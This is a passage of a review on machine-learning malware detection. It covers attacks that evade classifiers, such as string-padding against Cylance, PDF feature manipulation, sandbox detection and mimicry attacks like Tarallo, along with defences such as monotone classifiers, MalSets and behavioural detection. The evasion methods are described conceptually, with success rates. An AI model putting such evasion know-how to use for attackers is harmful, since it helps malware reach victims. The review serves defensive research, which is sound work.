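In July 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber, a Sydney security company, got most of the malware they tried past Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network. They did this by appending a selected list of text strings to each malicious file. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that this worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported success rate of about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's own tests. The attack took little effort or skill, because an attacker could add the strings to any executable file without rewriting it.

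Cylance's repair both restricted the inputs and hardened the model. The company removed the features that were easiest to tamper with, changed the model to detect when certain features carry too much weight, and added tamper checks to the feature extraction software. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the known strings, but thought the remaining features would almost certainly leave attackers enough freedom to evade detection. It inferred this from attacks on neural networks that recognise faces and road scenes, and knew of no public evidence on whether a file's structure restricts an attacker more than an image's does. The comparison with images is imperfect because an altered program still has to work, but CERT's doubt is reasonable, since one easy change may be enough.

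An earlier attack on PDFrate, an online service that rated PDF files, shows that an attacker doesn't need to control most of the features. PDFrate computed 202 features by searching a file's raw bytes for patterns, without interpreting the document as a PDF reader does, so content that PDF readers ignore could still affect the rating. Šrndić and Laskov, in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, added such content to 100 malicious files. They could set about a sixth of the features freely and increase the values of another sixth. This lowered PDFrate's estimates of how likely the files were to be malicious from almost 100% to a median of about 33%.

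PDFrate's designers had proposed adding examples of an expected attack to the training data. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that this worked against the expected attack, but detection accuracy fell below 10% when they used a different one.

### Features that move only one way

Whether adding content to a file helps the attacker depends partly on how the designer turns a signal into a feature. Suppose a malicious program contains 100 readable strings, 50 of them suspicious, and the attacker adds 900 harmless ones. The count of suspicious strings stays at 50, but their share falls from 50% to 5%, so a classifier that uses the share has much weaker evidence that the program is malicious.

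The count is a one-way feature, meaning the changes available to the attacker can raise it but not lower it. EMBER includes many features that are proportions, such as the relative frequency of each byte value in a file's readable strings. Gimenez and colleagues advise against using proportions because an attacker can dilute them by adding content to the file.

A one-way feature isn't enough by itself. A classifier might learn that programs with more than 200 suspicious strings are usually harmless security tools, and the attacker could then add suspicious strings until the count passed 200. A monotone classifier rules this out because its score never falls when a feature value rises. If every feature is one-way, any program P′ that the attacker can make from P has feature values at least as high as those of P, so

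φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), and therefore f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)).

If P scores above the threshold, so does P′. This holds no matter how many permitted changes the attacker makes, even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier.

Gimenez and colleagues also show that, conversely, every robust classifier is equivalent to a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. The simplest example uses the robust classifier's own verdict as the only feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. By the definition of robustness, no permitted change can turn a 1 into a 0, so this feature is one-way, and a monotone classifier only has to repeat it. So if an accurate robust detector exists, an equally accurate monotone one does too. But this doesn't help the designer find the right features, because the construction starts with a robust classifier.

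The published proof also needs a small correction. It assumes that a robust classifier's score never falls, but the definition of robustness requires only that a malicious verdict stay malicious. With a threshold of 0.5, a score could fall from 0.9 to 0.8 without violating the definition. The argument works if it uses the verdict instead of the score.

### Forty features against thousands

Gimenez and colleagues chose their 40 features assuming the attacker has a working malicious program but not its source code. Some are hard to reduce automatically, such as the number of sections in the file and the number of functions it imports. Others are signs of tampering, such as a removed signature.

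They trained several classifiers on 12,000 harmless programs and 12,000 malicious ones from 120 families, then tested them on 4,611 other harmless programs and 55,000 malicious ones from 550 other families. They measured clean performance by AUC, where guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

The robustness test used eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files that each classifier had detected. The attacks preserved what the program did, used only the classifier's output and had 60 seconds each. The paper's text defines robustness as the share of decisions that at least one attack evaded, but its tables show the reverse, since a classifier that every file evaded scores 0%. The figures below are therefore the share of files for which all eight attacks failed.

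| Classifier | AUC, 40 features | Robustness, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Robustness, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 83.7% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |

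When a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, used EMBER's features, 38 of the 200 files evaded it. Only three did when it used the 40 hand-picked features, which lowered its AUC by only 1.6 points. The difference was greatest for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a file according to the most similar files in its training data. All 200 files evaded it when it used EMBER's features, but only 13 did when it used the hand-picked ones. Nobody had hardened this classifier, so the improvement came entirely from its inputs.

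The monotone classifiers did slightly worse with EMBER than the ordinary ones in this test. A monotone classifier protects against additions to a file only if they can't lower the values of its features, and they can lower many of EMBER's.

With the 40 features, the monotone classifiers resisted every attack, as the proof implies, but they were much worse at telling malicious files from harmless ones. The constraint lowered AUC by 16 points for the boosted trees and 21 for the neural network. The ordinary neural network also resisted every attack, with an AUC of 89.9%. Gimenez and colleagues prefer the ordinary random forest as the best compromise. That choice is reasonable against these eight attacks, which came from an existing toolkit and were not designed for the 40 features. An attacker who studied the random forest might do better against it, but the guarantee for the monotone classifiers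 would still hold for any attacker who can't lower the features.

It is also hard to judge from AUC how much detection suffers with the smaller feature set, because two classifiers with AUCs of 94.6% and 96.2% could differ greatly in how much malware they catch at a very low false-positive rate.

Monotone classifiers likely lose accuracy in part because large harmless programs also have many sections, imports and strings. An ordinary classifier can use other features as evidence that such a program is harmless. A monotone one can't use any one-way feature this way, so it has to flag the large program or raise the threshold and miss more malware. Using shares instead of counts would correct for size, but because a share depends on the total, an attacker can lower it by adding other content.

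### Learning from attacks which features to keep

Choosing the 40 features took expert knowledge of Windows malware. Gimenez and colleagues also tested ways of learning from examples what attackers can change. They gave each method 1,033 manipulated programs along with the originals. Subtracting the original's feature values from the manipulated version's gives a list of changes, δ, which is positive for features that rose and negative for those that fell.

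The simplest method discards every feature whose value fell in any of the examples. Adversarial training keeps all the features and trains the classifier on the manipulated programs. The third method, ERDALT, is a neural network that learns combinations of features that the observed changes can't lower.

An attacker may be able to replace one system call with another that does the same job. The swap lowers the first call's count by one and raises the second's by one, so the simple method would discard the first count. ERDALT can instead add the two counts, and the swap doesn't change their sum. Merging "money" and "cash" in a spam filter works the same way, except that here the network learns which counts to combine.

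ERDALT has two parts. The first, L, computes weighted sums of the original features, and training pushes it towards weights for which L(δ) is never negative for any observed change. The second is a monotone classifier that reads those sums. If the attacker makes n changes in a row, then

L(φ(P′)) = L(φ(P)) + L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ L(φ(P)),

so the score can't fall. The proof assumes that training covers every change the attacker can make, and that each change has one of a limited number of effects on the features. Counts can satisfy the second condition, but shares generally don't. Adding 900 harmless strings lowered the share of suspicious strings by 45 points in the earlier example, but would lower it by only about four points in a program with 10,000 strings, half of them suspicious. Since EMBER contains shares, the guarantee does not strictly apply to ERDALT in this experiment.

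The table compares the methods using EMBER's features.

| Defence | Classifier | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Discarding features that fell | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | Random forest | 97.6% | About 95% |
| None | Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| ERDALT | Neural network | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | Neural network | 85.5% | 100% |

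Discarding features gave a slightly higher AUC here than choosing them by hand, and no attacks succeeded. This method treated the features that describe bytes and strings as fragile, a far larger group than the 17 modifiable features counted earlier. ERDALT could still use many of these features in combination. ERDALT needed both of its parts for the best result, since robustness was 71.5% with the monotone classifier but no weighted sums, and 91.0% with the weighted sums and an ordinary classifier.

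Adversarial training had the best AUC and let through only a few more files than the other methods. The comparison probably favours all three methods, because the training examples and test attacks appear to come from the same toolkit. An attacker who found a new way to lower a feature could defeat a feature selection that was perfect in this test. A human expert might have foreseen the new attack, so the automatic method's small advantage over the hand-picked features isn't strong evidence that it is safer.

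### Making a feature one-way

A designer can often turn a fragile feature into a one-way feature by encoding the same signal differently. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) reviewed about 200,000 yes-or-no features of Windows programs, assessing whether an attacker could easily switch each one on or off. They dropped those that were easy to switch in both directions. They kept all or part of eight of the 13 categories, leaving about 100,000 features.

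| Signal | Weakness of the obvious encoding | One-way version |
|---|---|---|
| Imported functions | The attacker can load a function when the program runs instead of listing it in the file | One feature for either kind of import |
| Packer, a tool that hides a program's contents | Changing packers switches one feature off and another on | Whether the program uses any packer |
| Digital signature | The attacker can create a new signer and sign the file | Whether the signature of a particular trusted signer is missing |

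The last row shows that a monotone classifier can use some evidence that a program is harmless. A signature from Microsoft suggests that a program is safe, so its absence is slightly suspicious. An attacker can't easily add Microsoft's signature, and removing it only raises suspicion. Incer and colleagues chose the trusted signers by finding those that had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones, and then checking the list by hand.

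The data came from VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products and also runs them in a sandbox. Some of the features, such as which files a program opens, are therefore behavioural rather than static. The same reasoning about direction applies to both kinds.

Incer and colleagues trained a monotone classifier on the reduced set and an ordinary one on all the features. They did this for five dates in 2013 and 2014, each time training on 500,000 earlier scans and testing on the next 40,000. On average, the monotone classifier caught 61.9% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1.0%, and the ordinary one caught 74.6% at 0.9%. The gap, which Incer and colleagues call the cost of security, averaged about 13 points and ranged from 8 to 20 between dates. Because they removed half the features and added the monotone constraint together, the comparison doesn't show how much each change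 contributed to the loss.

They did not attack the monotone classifier, so the claim that it resists evasion depends on the mathematical guarantee and on their judgement about which changes are hard. They acknowledge that an attacker could probably avoid importing a particular function, but expect this to take more than trivial work.

### Running a monotone classifier beside an ordinary one

A defender can use a monotone classifier alongside an ordinary one. Incer and colleagues also built a combined detector that flags a file if either classifier does. To keep false positives near 1%, each classifier has to use a stricter threshold than it would alone. The table gives one combination for November 2013. The last column assumes that attackers always evade the ordinary classifier and never evade the monotone one.

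| Detector | False-positive rate | Detection without attacks | Detection under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91% | 73.7% | 0% |
| Monotone | 1.10% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Combined | 1.10% | 72.9% | 55.9% |

The combined detector is almost as good as the ordinary one when no attackers adapt, and it still catches more than half of the malware when they all do. By the earlier break-even calculation, the monotone classifier alone would catch more only if attackers had adapted more than about two thirds of the malicious files, so the combination looks like the better choice for most defenders.

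Inspired by Incer and colleagues, Microsoft added monotone logistic regression models to its Defender antivirus service in late 2018, and in 2019 it reported using three monotone classifiers. They run beside the ordinary models and catch less malware overall. But on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that the rest of the system missed. This is Microsoft's own figure, reported without a false-positive rate or the total number of devices. It shows that the model was useful, but not how often attackers defeated the others.

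Microsoft combines its classifiers using another learned model instead of flagging a file whenever one of them does. The guarantee for one classifier may not extend to the combined system. If the final score is a weighted sum, for example, padding a file could lower the ordinary model's score enough for the file to escape detection, even if the monotone score stays the same. Incer and colleagues avoided this by flagging every file that the monotone classifier flagged, whatever the other classifier did. Microsoft doesn't say whether its final model has the same property.

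Microsoft gives signed malware as an example of what its monotone models catch. LockerGoga, ransomware that attackers used against industrial companies in 2019, carried a valid digital signature. In many such cases, the attackers impersonate a real business to get a signing certificate. Microsoft's monotone models ignore these certificates, so the signature did not help LockerGoga evade them. This doesn't directly contradict how Incer and colleagues treat signatures, since a certificate in the name of an unknown company would not match their list of trusted signers. A signature made with a key stolen from a listed company would match, and one of their features would then be much easier to change than they assumed.

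### Keeping the strongest evidence instead of the total

The most recent of these systems, MalSets, tries to reduce the drawbacks of a monotone classifier. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, built it for Android apps, using the strings that Drebin extracts, such as permissions and system calls, as inputs. They observe that linear classifiers and ordinary neural networks both start by adding up a weight for each string in the app. An attacker can therefore cancel the malicious evidence by adding enough strings whose weights have the opposite sign, just as a spammer can get past a filter by adding good words.

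MalSets keeps the largest value instead of the total. A network converts each string s into 200 numbers, hⱼ(s), none of them negative. For an app with the set of strings S, MalSets takes the largest value in each position,

rⱼ(S) = max hⱼ(s) over all s in S,

and the score is a weighted sum of these 200 maximums in which no weight is negative. If three strings have the values 5, 1 and 0 in some position, the maximum is 5. Adding a hundred strings with the value 0 leaves it at 5, whereas the average would fall from 2 to about 0.06. Additions can only raise a maximum or leave it alone, and because the weights aren't negative, they can't lower the score.

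Taking maximums is not enough without the restriction on the weights. When Herzog and colleagues allowed negative weights, the attacker still could not lower any of the 200 values but could raise those that the classifier associated with harmless apps. An attacker with full knowledge of this classifier succeeded 96.5% of the time.

MalSets also expands the set of strings the classifier can use. Detectors of this type usually keep a fixed list of about 10,000 strings from their training data. In this dataset, that list covered only 27% of the strings in a typical app from the test period, and 85% of the distinct strings from that period had never appeared in the training year. MalSets instead uses a general text encoder, a model that turns any text into numbers, so it can also process new strings.

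This matters especially for a monotone classifier, which can't flag a malicious app without also flagging any harmless app that contains all the same features. Herzog and colleagues found such a harmless app for 32% of malware when they used the fixed list of 10,000 strings, but for only 3% when they used every string.

They tested MalSets on a collection of 224,965 apps from Google Play, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained it on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and reported results for the 30 months from July 2022. They measured performance by the F1 score:

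F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

A detector that catches 40% of malware and is right in 40% of the alarms it raises has an F1 score of 40%. One that catches 80% but is right in only 20% of its alarms has an F1 score of 32%, because a low rate on either measure lowers the score.

Herzog and colleagues simulated five attacks that each added as many as 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to a detected app. The simulation used records of how each piece of code affects the features. None of the attacks got a detected app past MalSets, but they succeeded between 31.7% and 96.5% of the time against the unconstrained version. The zero success rate against MalSets follows from the mathematics, so it mainly confirms that the system works as designed.

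The table shows what the monotone constraint cost when nobody attacked.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| MalSets and its unconstrained version | 48.1% | 38.4% |

MalSets lost about a fifth of its F1, the smallest proportion of the four, though the linear classifier lost fewer points. MalSets ended at 38.4%, slightly above the ordinary neural network and a large improvement over earlier monotone detectors. An F1 that low still means many missed malicious apps, many false alarms or both.

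Whether the constraint's benefits outweigh its drawbacks depends on how quickly the defender can learn from attacks. When the attacker with full knowledge targeted each month's model and the attacked apps never entered the training data, the unconstrained version's F1 fell to 2.3%. When the attacked apps were available for labelling and retraining, its F1 recovered to 36.7%, close to MalSets' 38.4%. It reached only 30.3% when the attacker also made the apps look clearly harmless, so that the system was less likely to select them for an analyst to label. The unconstrained version may therefore be the better choice for a defender who faces few adaptive attackers and can label their apps promptly, while MalSets is safer where labels come late or attackers can keep their apps from reaching analysts.

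### What a guarantee against additions leaves out

These guarantees cover only attackers who can raise feature values but not lower them. Removing a feature can lower a monotone classifier's score, so an attacker who can't succeed by padding a file has a reason to remove features instead. The malware's author has the source code and may be able to rewrite the function that reveals the program as malicious. Herzog and colleagues describe removing malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem, which their guarantee does not cover.

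Obfuscation, which disguises a program's code or contents, can also lower many features at once. A packer can hide imports and strings from a scanner that reads only the file, so their counts fall even though the program still uses them when it runs. In the scheme of Incer and colleagues, packing switches on a feature that marks the file as packed. This makes packing more suspicious, but the guarantee no longer applies if other features have fallen. Their sandbox data reduces the problem because it includes functions that the program loads while running. A purely static classifier lacks this data, and a dropper can hide the malicious program from it completely.

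A guarantee against additions also requires the software that extracts the features to find everything in the altered file that it found in the original. If it reads only the first part of a large file, an attacker who can insert content near the beginning may push suspicious material past the point where the software stops reading. The feature values then fall even though the attacker has removed nothing from the program. The same can happen if an unusual addition makes the software fail partway through the file.

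Incer and colleagues and Herzog and colleagues both leave out poisoning, in which the attacker influences the training data. For example, an attacker could publish harmless apps that contain strings from a planned piece of malware. If the defender collects these apps and correctly labels them harmless, retraining may teach the classifier that the strings aren't suspicious. The retrained classifier is still monotone, so adding content to a file it flags still can't make the file pass as harmless. But it may fail to flag the new malware even if the attacker adds nothing to it.

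## Malware that is run: using execution behaviour as the input

A malware author can easily disguise a file, for example with a packer or a dropper, but changing what the program does when it runs is harder. Ransomware has to make the victim's files unreadable, and a credential stealer has to read stored passwords and send them to someone. A classifier that uses these actions as its input can ignore how the author disguised the code.

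The defender can use only recorded behaviour. Malware can stay inactive during the recording or hide its actions among harmless ones. A recording made on a victim's computer may also reveal the attack only after it has done damage.

### From a running program to a list of features

Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, call the record of one program run a trace. It lists, in order, the program's actions on the system, such as opening files and starting other programs.

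A defender can record traces in a sandbox or on users' own computers. Sandbox software runs and logs the program on an isolated machine for a few minutes, and may click buttons to imitate a user. On a user's computer, security software logs the program while the person works. Kaya and colleagues describe monitoring on users' computers as the last of several stages. Blocklists and known signatures settle the easy cases, a static classifier settles more, and the behavioural classifier judges only the programs still in doubt. By then the program is running, so if it is malicious, it has already infected the computer.

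The table shows an invented ransomware trace, much shorter than a real one.

| Step | Recorded action | Does the attack need it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Creates a marker that stops a second copy from starting | No |
| 2 | Reads the computer's language setting | No |
| 3 | Lists the files in the Documents folder | It needs some way to find files |
| 4 | Reads budget.xlsx | Yes |
| 5 | Overwrites budget.xlsx with data that looks random | Yes, or something equivalent |
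| 6 | Reads thesis.docx | Yes |
| 7 | Overwrites thesis.docx with data that looks random | Yes, or something equivalent |
| 8 | Creates a text file with payment instructions | The victim needs instructions in some form |

Feature extraction turns this list into numbers. It should replace specific names with general ones, since few other victims will have a file called thesis.docx. One encoding counts each kind of action, so "overwrite a document" gets a count of two here. Another counts short runs of consecutive actions, such as "read a document, overwrite a document", which also occurs twice. A neural network can instead take the whole sequence as input, in order.

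### What the attack needs and what only accompanies it

Steps 4 to 7 are the attack. The malware's author could drop the language check, or show the payment instructions as a picture, and the victim's files would still be unreadable. A classifier trained on traces like this one may still rely on the language check, so the defender has to separate the actions an attack requires from those that tend to accompany it.

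The program can vary even the actions it must perform. It could write an encrypted copy of each document and delete the original, or divide the work among several processes. A feature that counts the documents each process overwrites would miss the first method and undercount the second. A safer feature would record the result, such as how many of the user's documents have become unreadable in the last minute, whichever process was responsible. The spam filter that merged "money" and "cash" into one feature used the same approach.

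A feature defined by the result of a program's actions is harder for malware to avoid, but more harmless programs may share it. Compression and encryption tools, like ransomware, turn readable documents into data that looks random, so the classifier needs further evidence to tell them apart, such as whether the user started the program and chose the files. Credential theft is easier to distinguish from harmless behaviour because few programs other than the browser have a reason to open the browser's password store.

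Some malware needs only behaviour that is also common in legitimate programs. A downloader, for example, only has to fetch another program and start it, as software updaters do. An attacker cannot easily remove this behaviour, but it is weak evidence that a program is malicious.

### Staying quiet in the sandbox

Malware can hide even its required behaviour by recognising the sandbox and doing nothing suspicious there. Kaya and colleagues cite an estimate that 40% to 80% of malware evades sandboxes. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of the malware that doesn't evade the sandbox and none of the rest. It would catch 57% of all malware (0.6 × 95%) if 40% evades the sandbox, and 19% if 80% does. Its measured detection rate would still be 95% in a test that left out programs with no visible behaviour.

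Defenders have tried to make sandboxes look like real computers, and malware authors have looked for remaining differences. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) describes this history in generations. Malware first looked for signs of the software that runs virtual machines, which defenders then removed or disguised. Next it measured timing, and defenders moved some analysis to physical machines. Later it looked for signs that a person had used the computer, such as browser history. The study cites Miramirkhani and colleagues, who could tell real computers from sandboxes by such signs with about 93% accuracy. Defenders responded by giving their sandboxes an artificial history.

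Sui and colleagues tested whether traces of AI software also distinguish real computers from sandboxes. They collected 450 such traces, including settings folders and installed packages, from 284 open-source projects, then looked for them on seven sandboxes and three real computers with AI software. Twelve of the traces appeared on the real computers and on none of the sandboxes, while older checks for virtual machines did not reliably tell the two apart. To confirm that AI software caused the difference, they installed it on a clean machine in 214 steps, and the share of checks that found something rose from 0.6% to 17.8%.

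A defender can create an empty folder with the right name, but simple checks of its contents would expose the fake. Sui and colleagues conclude that building a convincing imitation takes far more work than detecting a crude one, because the defender has to install real AI software and keep it up to date.

However, three computers are a small sample, and the researchers chose them because they had AI software. Malware that stayed inactive on computers without such software would also spare the real victims who lack it. If only a third of the intended victims had it, the attacker would give up the other two thirds to avoid the sandbox. An attacker who targets software developers would therefore lose few victims to this check, while one who wants to infect as many computers as possible would lose many.

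The defender can also interfere with the malware's checks. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) presents ABLE, a system that starts with the log of a program that exited early. A language model looks for the check that led to the exit and writes a rule for skipping it. The sandbox runs the program again under that rule. If the program still exits early, the model uses the failure to write a better rule.

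One example is StealC, a program that steals information and contains an expiry date. If the date has passed, StealC exits before it contacts its operator, so an ordinary sandbox records no theft. Skipping the date check reveals the rest of its behaviour.

On 334 real malware samples, ABLE got past the checks 79% of the time, and 29.5% of those successes needed more than one attempt. It also identified the malware's family in 47% more cases than existing platforms. In the invented example, getting 79% of the quiet programs to run normally would raise overall detection from 57% to about 87%. That estimate is probably too high, because a success means only that ABLE's rule took effect and the program ran further than before. The program may still stop at a later check without revealing its attack.

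### Whether scanners act on what they see

A sandbox helps only if the scanner runs the program and uses the result. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations*, tested this with apps that contained no malware but downloaded some from the researchers' server when started. They prepared 2,000 known malicious apps for download and submitted the downloaders to VirusTotal. Over seven days, the server received 50,543 requests, which the researchers traced to 49 scanning organisations or sites. Only one antivirus engine, Ikarus, flagged the apps in that time. VirusTotal also used sandboxes from two antivirus companies, but those companies' engines on the site did not flag the apps.

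In a second test, 1,000 apps waited for an event, such as an incoming text message, before downloading anything. The researchers tried ten kinds of event and found clear evidence that sandboxes had triggered four of them. No engine flagged any of these apps.

The number of requests is a poor measure of how many scanners ran the apps. A scanner can find a web address in an app's code and visit it without starting the app, and Meng and colleagues suspect that this explains many of the requests. They also couldn't observe sandboxes that block outside connections. The lack of detections is stronger evidence, since the malware was already well known and the engines had a week to respond. But it doesn't show what the same companies' products would do on a phone, where they could scan the downloaded app.

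### Hiding an attack among normal actions

Malware that does run its attack can try to make the trace look normal. Wagner and Soto introduced the term "mimicry attack" for this in their 2002 paper, *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*. They studied intrusion detectors that learn how a computer's software normally behaves and raise an alarm when it behaves differently. Such detectors often use system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. Wagner and Soto developed a method for analysing how well a detector withstands mimicry, used it to break one published detector, and demonstrated an attack on a working system.

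A mimicry attack can evade detection while keeping the behaviour the attacker needs. The attacker adds calls that have no effect, or replaces a call with an equivalent one, until the sequence resembles one the detector classifies as normal. This works when the detector relies on the exact calls and their order instead of their combined effect.

*Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) tested an additive attack of this kind on modern neural networks. The system, also called Tarallo, records a malicious program running in a sandbox, calculates where extra harmless calls would most lower the detector's malware score, and alters the program to make those calls. The researchers then run the altered program, because an attack that works on a recorded trace may fail on the next run. The same malware can behave differently each time, depending on the network, the timing and other programs.

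Tarallo, the attack by Digregorio and colleagues, succeeded about 97% of the time when they only edited recorded traces and knew everything about the detector. It added at most 20% more calls. Adding calls at random under the same limit succeeded 27% of the time. In one collection of malware, Tarallo needed 27 extra calls on average, compared with 202 for an earlier attack, and half of the traces needed no more than 12. The malicious calls were all still in the traces, so a detector can depend heavily on the order of calls.

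The attack was less reliable on real programs. The headline success rate of up to 99% comes from the most favourable conditions, where 72 of 73 runs evaded the detector. With the loosest limits on what the attack could add, its two versions succeeded in 57% and 65% of runs. The altered malware still performed its original actions in 89% of cases. The true share may be higher, since some of the differences may have been ordinary variation between runs.

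Tarallo also evaded a detector it had not been designed for in 47% to 63% of runs. This detector used the details of each call, such as which file it opened, as well as the type of call. At the recommended false-positive rate of 0.1%, it could not reliably identify even the original malware, so the researchers had to lower its threshold to test evasion. With the lower threshold, its false-positive rate was between 10% and 32.5%, far too high for normal use. An attack can therefore transfer to an unfamiliar detector, but the experiment doesn't show how often it would defeat an accurate one.

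These rates are per run, not per program, which matters if a defender runs each file several times. A program that evades detection in 60% of its runs would evade it in five consecutive runs about 8% of the time if the runs were independent. Runs of the same program have a lot in common, so repeated runs would help less than this. Flagging a file after any suspicious run would also raise the false-positive rate unless the defender used a stricter threshold.

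A monotone classifier whose features only counted actions would resist the added calls, but not substitutions or malware that stays quiet.

### Keeping only groups of related actions

Another way to resist added calls is to discard them before classification. Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach*, divide behaviour into units, which are groups of calls that together serve one purpose. For example, "open, read, close" is a unit that accesses a file. If an attacker adds calls to produce "open, check time, read, check language, close", the unit's three calls still appear in the right order, so a filter keeps them and drops the other two.

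The system finds its units automatically in unmanipulated traces. It lists many short sequences of at least three calls, scores each by how well it distinguishes malicious from harmless behaviour, and keeps the best as "critical" units. It then looks for these units in each new trace, allowing other calls between a unit's calls, and discards every call that doesn't belong to a complete unit. A neural network classifies what remains, using both the individual calls and the units they form.

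Zhan and colleagues tested this on API calls, the requests programs make to ready-made software functions, recorded from Android apps in 2019. They trained a network to generate normal-looking calls and inserted them into the malicious sequences. The table gives the F1 score for different amounts of inserted material. The ordinary network in the comparison is an LSTM, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of what came before.

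| Detector | 5% inserted | 20% inserted | 40% inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 96.1% | 88.3% | 75.3% |
| LSTM that reads only the critical units | 96.1% | 93.8% | 87.0% |
| Adversarial training | 96.4% | 91.4% | 85.0% |
| Counts of critical calls, ignoring their order | 93.3% | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| Full system | 97.1% | 95.3% | 92.3% |

With no inserted calls, the LSTM scored 98.7% and the full system 98.3%, so filtering barely lowered the score. Much of the protection came from restricting the input. At the highest insertion rate, the same LSTM scored almost 12 points higher when its input was limited to the critical units. A simple detector that counted critical calls and ignored their order had the smallest drop in score as insertions increased, and it ended only about one point below the full system.

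The test did not include an adaptive attack. The inserted calls imitated normal behaviour in general, but an attacker who knew about the filter could insert complete harmless units, which the filter would keep. An attacker could also replace a call within a unit so that the filter no longer recognised the unit. Zhan and colleagues changed recorded sequences without rebuilding and running the apps, so the results don't show whether real malware could produce the changed sequences.

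The attack also may not require the critical units, because the system chooses them for how well they separate the two classes in the training data, as ordinary feature selection does. One malicious sequence that the researchers print consists of general-purpose calls, such as "size", "equals" and "hashCode", which harmless apps use constantly. To find out whether the attack requires a unit, a defender would have to remove or replace it and check whether the malware still worked, as Tong and colleagues did with malicious PDFs.

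Another test measured how well the method, trained on apps from 2013, classified apps from later years. Its average F1 score was 71.9%, compared with 69.1% for DroidSpan, an existing system that tracks how apps access sensitive data such as user accounts. With training data from 2014, the scores were 72.9% and 72.3%. These tests judged whole apps instead of short sequences, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table. DroidSpan's similar results suggest that a designer who chooses features based on what malware is built to obtain, such as private data, can do about as well as one who searches automatically for predictive sequences.

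### From the sandbox to users' computers

Monitoring users' computers avoids the problem of malware that recognises a sandbox, because such malware must still attack real computers. But a classifier trained in a sandbox may not work on users' computers. Kaya and colleagues measured this with about a million traces that a security company recorded on customers' Windows computers in over 100 countries between January and July 2018. The traces came from 900 malicious programs and 25,000 harmless ones, none of which the company's earlier checks could classify. The researchers also collected traces of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 harmless programs from two commercial sandboxes, and trained three types of detector. The table gives approximate detection rates for the best type at a false-positive rate of 1%.

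| Training traces | Test traces | Standard training | With the researchers' improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | 95% | Not applicable |
| Sandbox | Users' computers | 17% | 22% |
| Users' computers | Users' computers | 49% | 52% |

The gap arises partly because the programs were harder to classify. Earlier stages had already dealt with the easy ones, whereas standard test collections contain a lot of familiar malware. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted the mix of programs in the sandbox test to reflect this, detection fell from 95% to about 60%.

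The rest of the gap has more to do with programs behaving differently in different environments. Related malware produces nearly identical traces in one sandbox, so a classifier can learn quirks of that sandbox instead of the attack. The best detector caught about 95% of malware in the sandbox where it was trained, but only 60% to 70% in the other. Training on both sandboxes hardly improved detection on users' computers.

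Malware that recognises a sandbox also distorts the training data. It often exits early and leaves a very short trace, so the classifier learns to treat short traces as malicious. This raises detection in sandbox tests, but on a real computer the same malware keeps running and its trace is no longer short. A classifier that relies on short traces might therefore catch nearly all malware in the sandbox, rather than the 57% in the invented example, and still fail on real computers.

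Training on traces from users' computers helps, but the same program behaves differently on different machines. With one trace per program in the training data, the best detector caught 43.0% of malware. Using up to four traces raised this to 49.5%, but using up to 16 raised it only to 49.9%. Kaya and colleagues also trained the detectors to classify different traces of one program the same way. This should favour behaviour that the program shows on every machine, including what its attack requires. Combined with changes to the training data or its labels, this method added only three to five points.

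The low detection rates are for the behavioural classifier alone, and antivirus products also have earlier stages, so they need not miss half of all malware. If the earlier stages catch 900 of 1,000 malicious programs, a behavioural classifier that catches 49% of the remaining 100 raises the total to 949, which is a useful gain. False alarms can still be a problem. The test on users' computers included about 400 malicious programs and 8,100 harmless ones. At the rates in the table, the classifier would flag about 196 of the malicious programs and 81 of the harmless ones, so nearly three in ten alarms would be false. The proportion would be higher if malware were rarer.

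The evidence is also limited because the data is from 2018, the test set has only a few hundred malicious programs, and the traces record only certain types of action. The researchers also used the test results to choose which versions of each detector to report, which probably made the figures slightly too high. They knew of no other dataset that allowed a test on users' computers at this scale, so it is hard to say how much better a current product would do.

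### Time, damage and privacy

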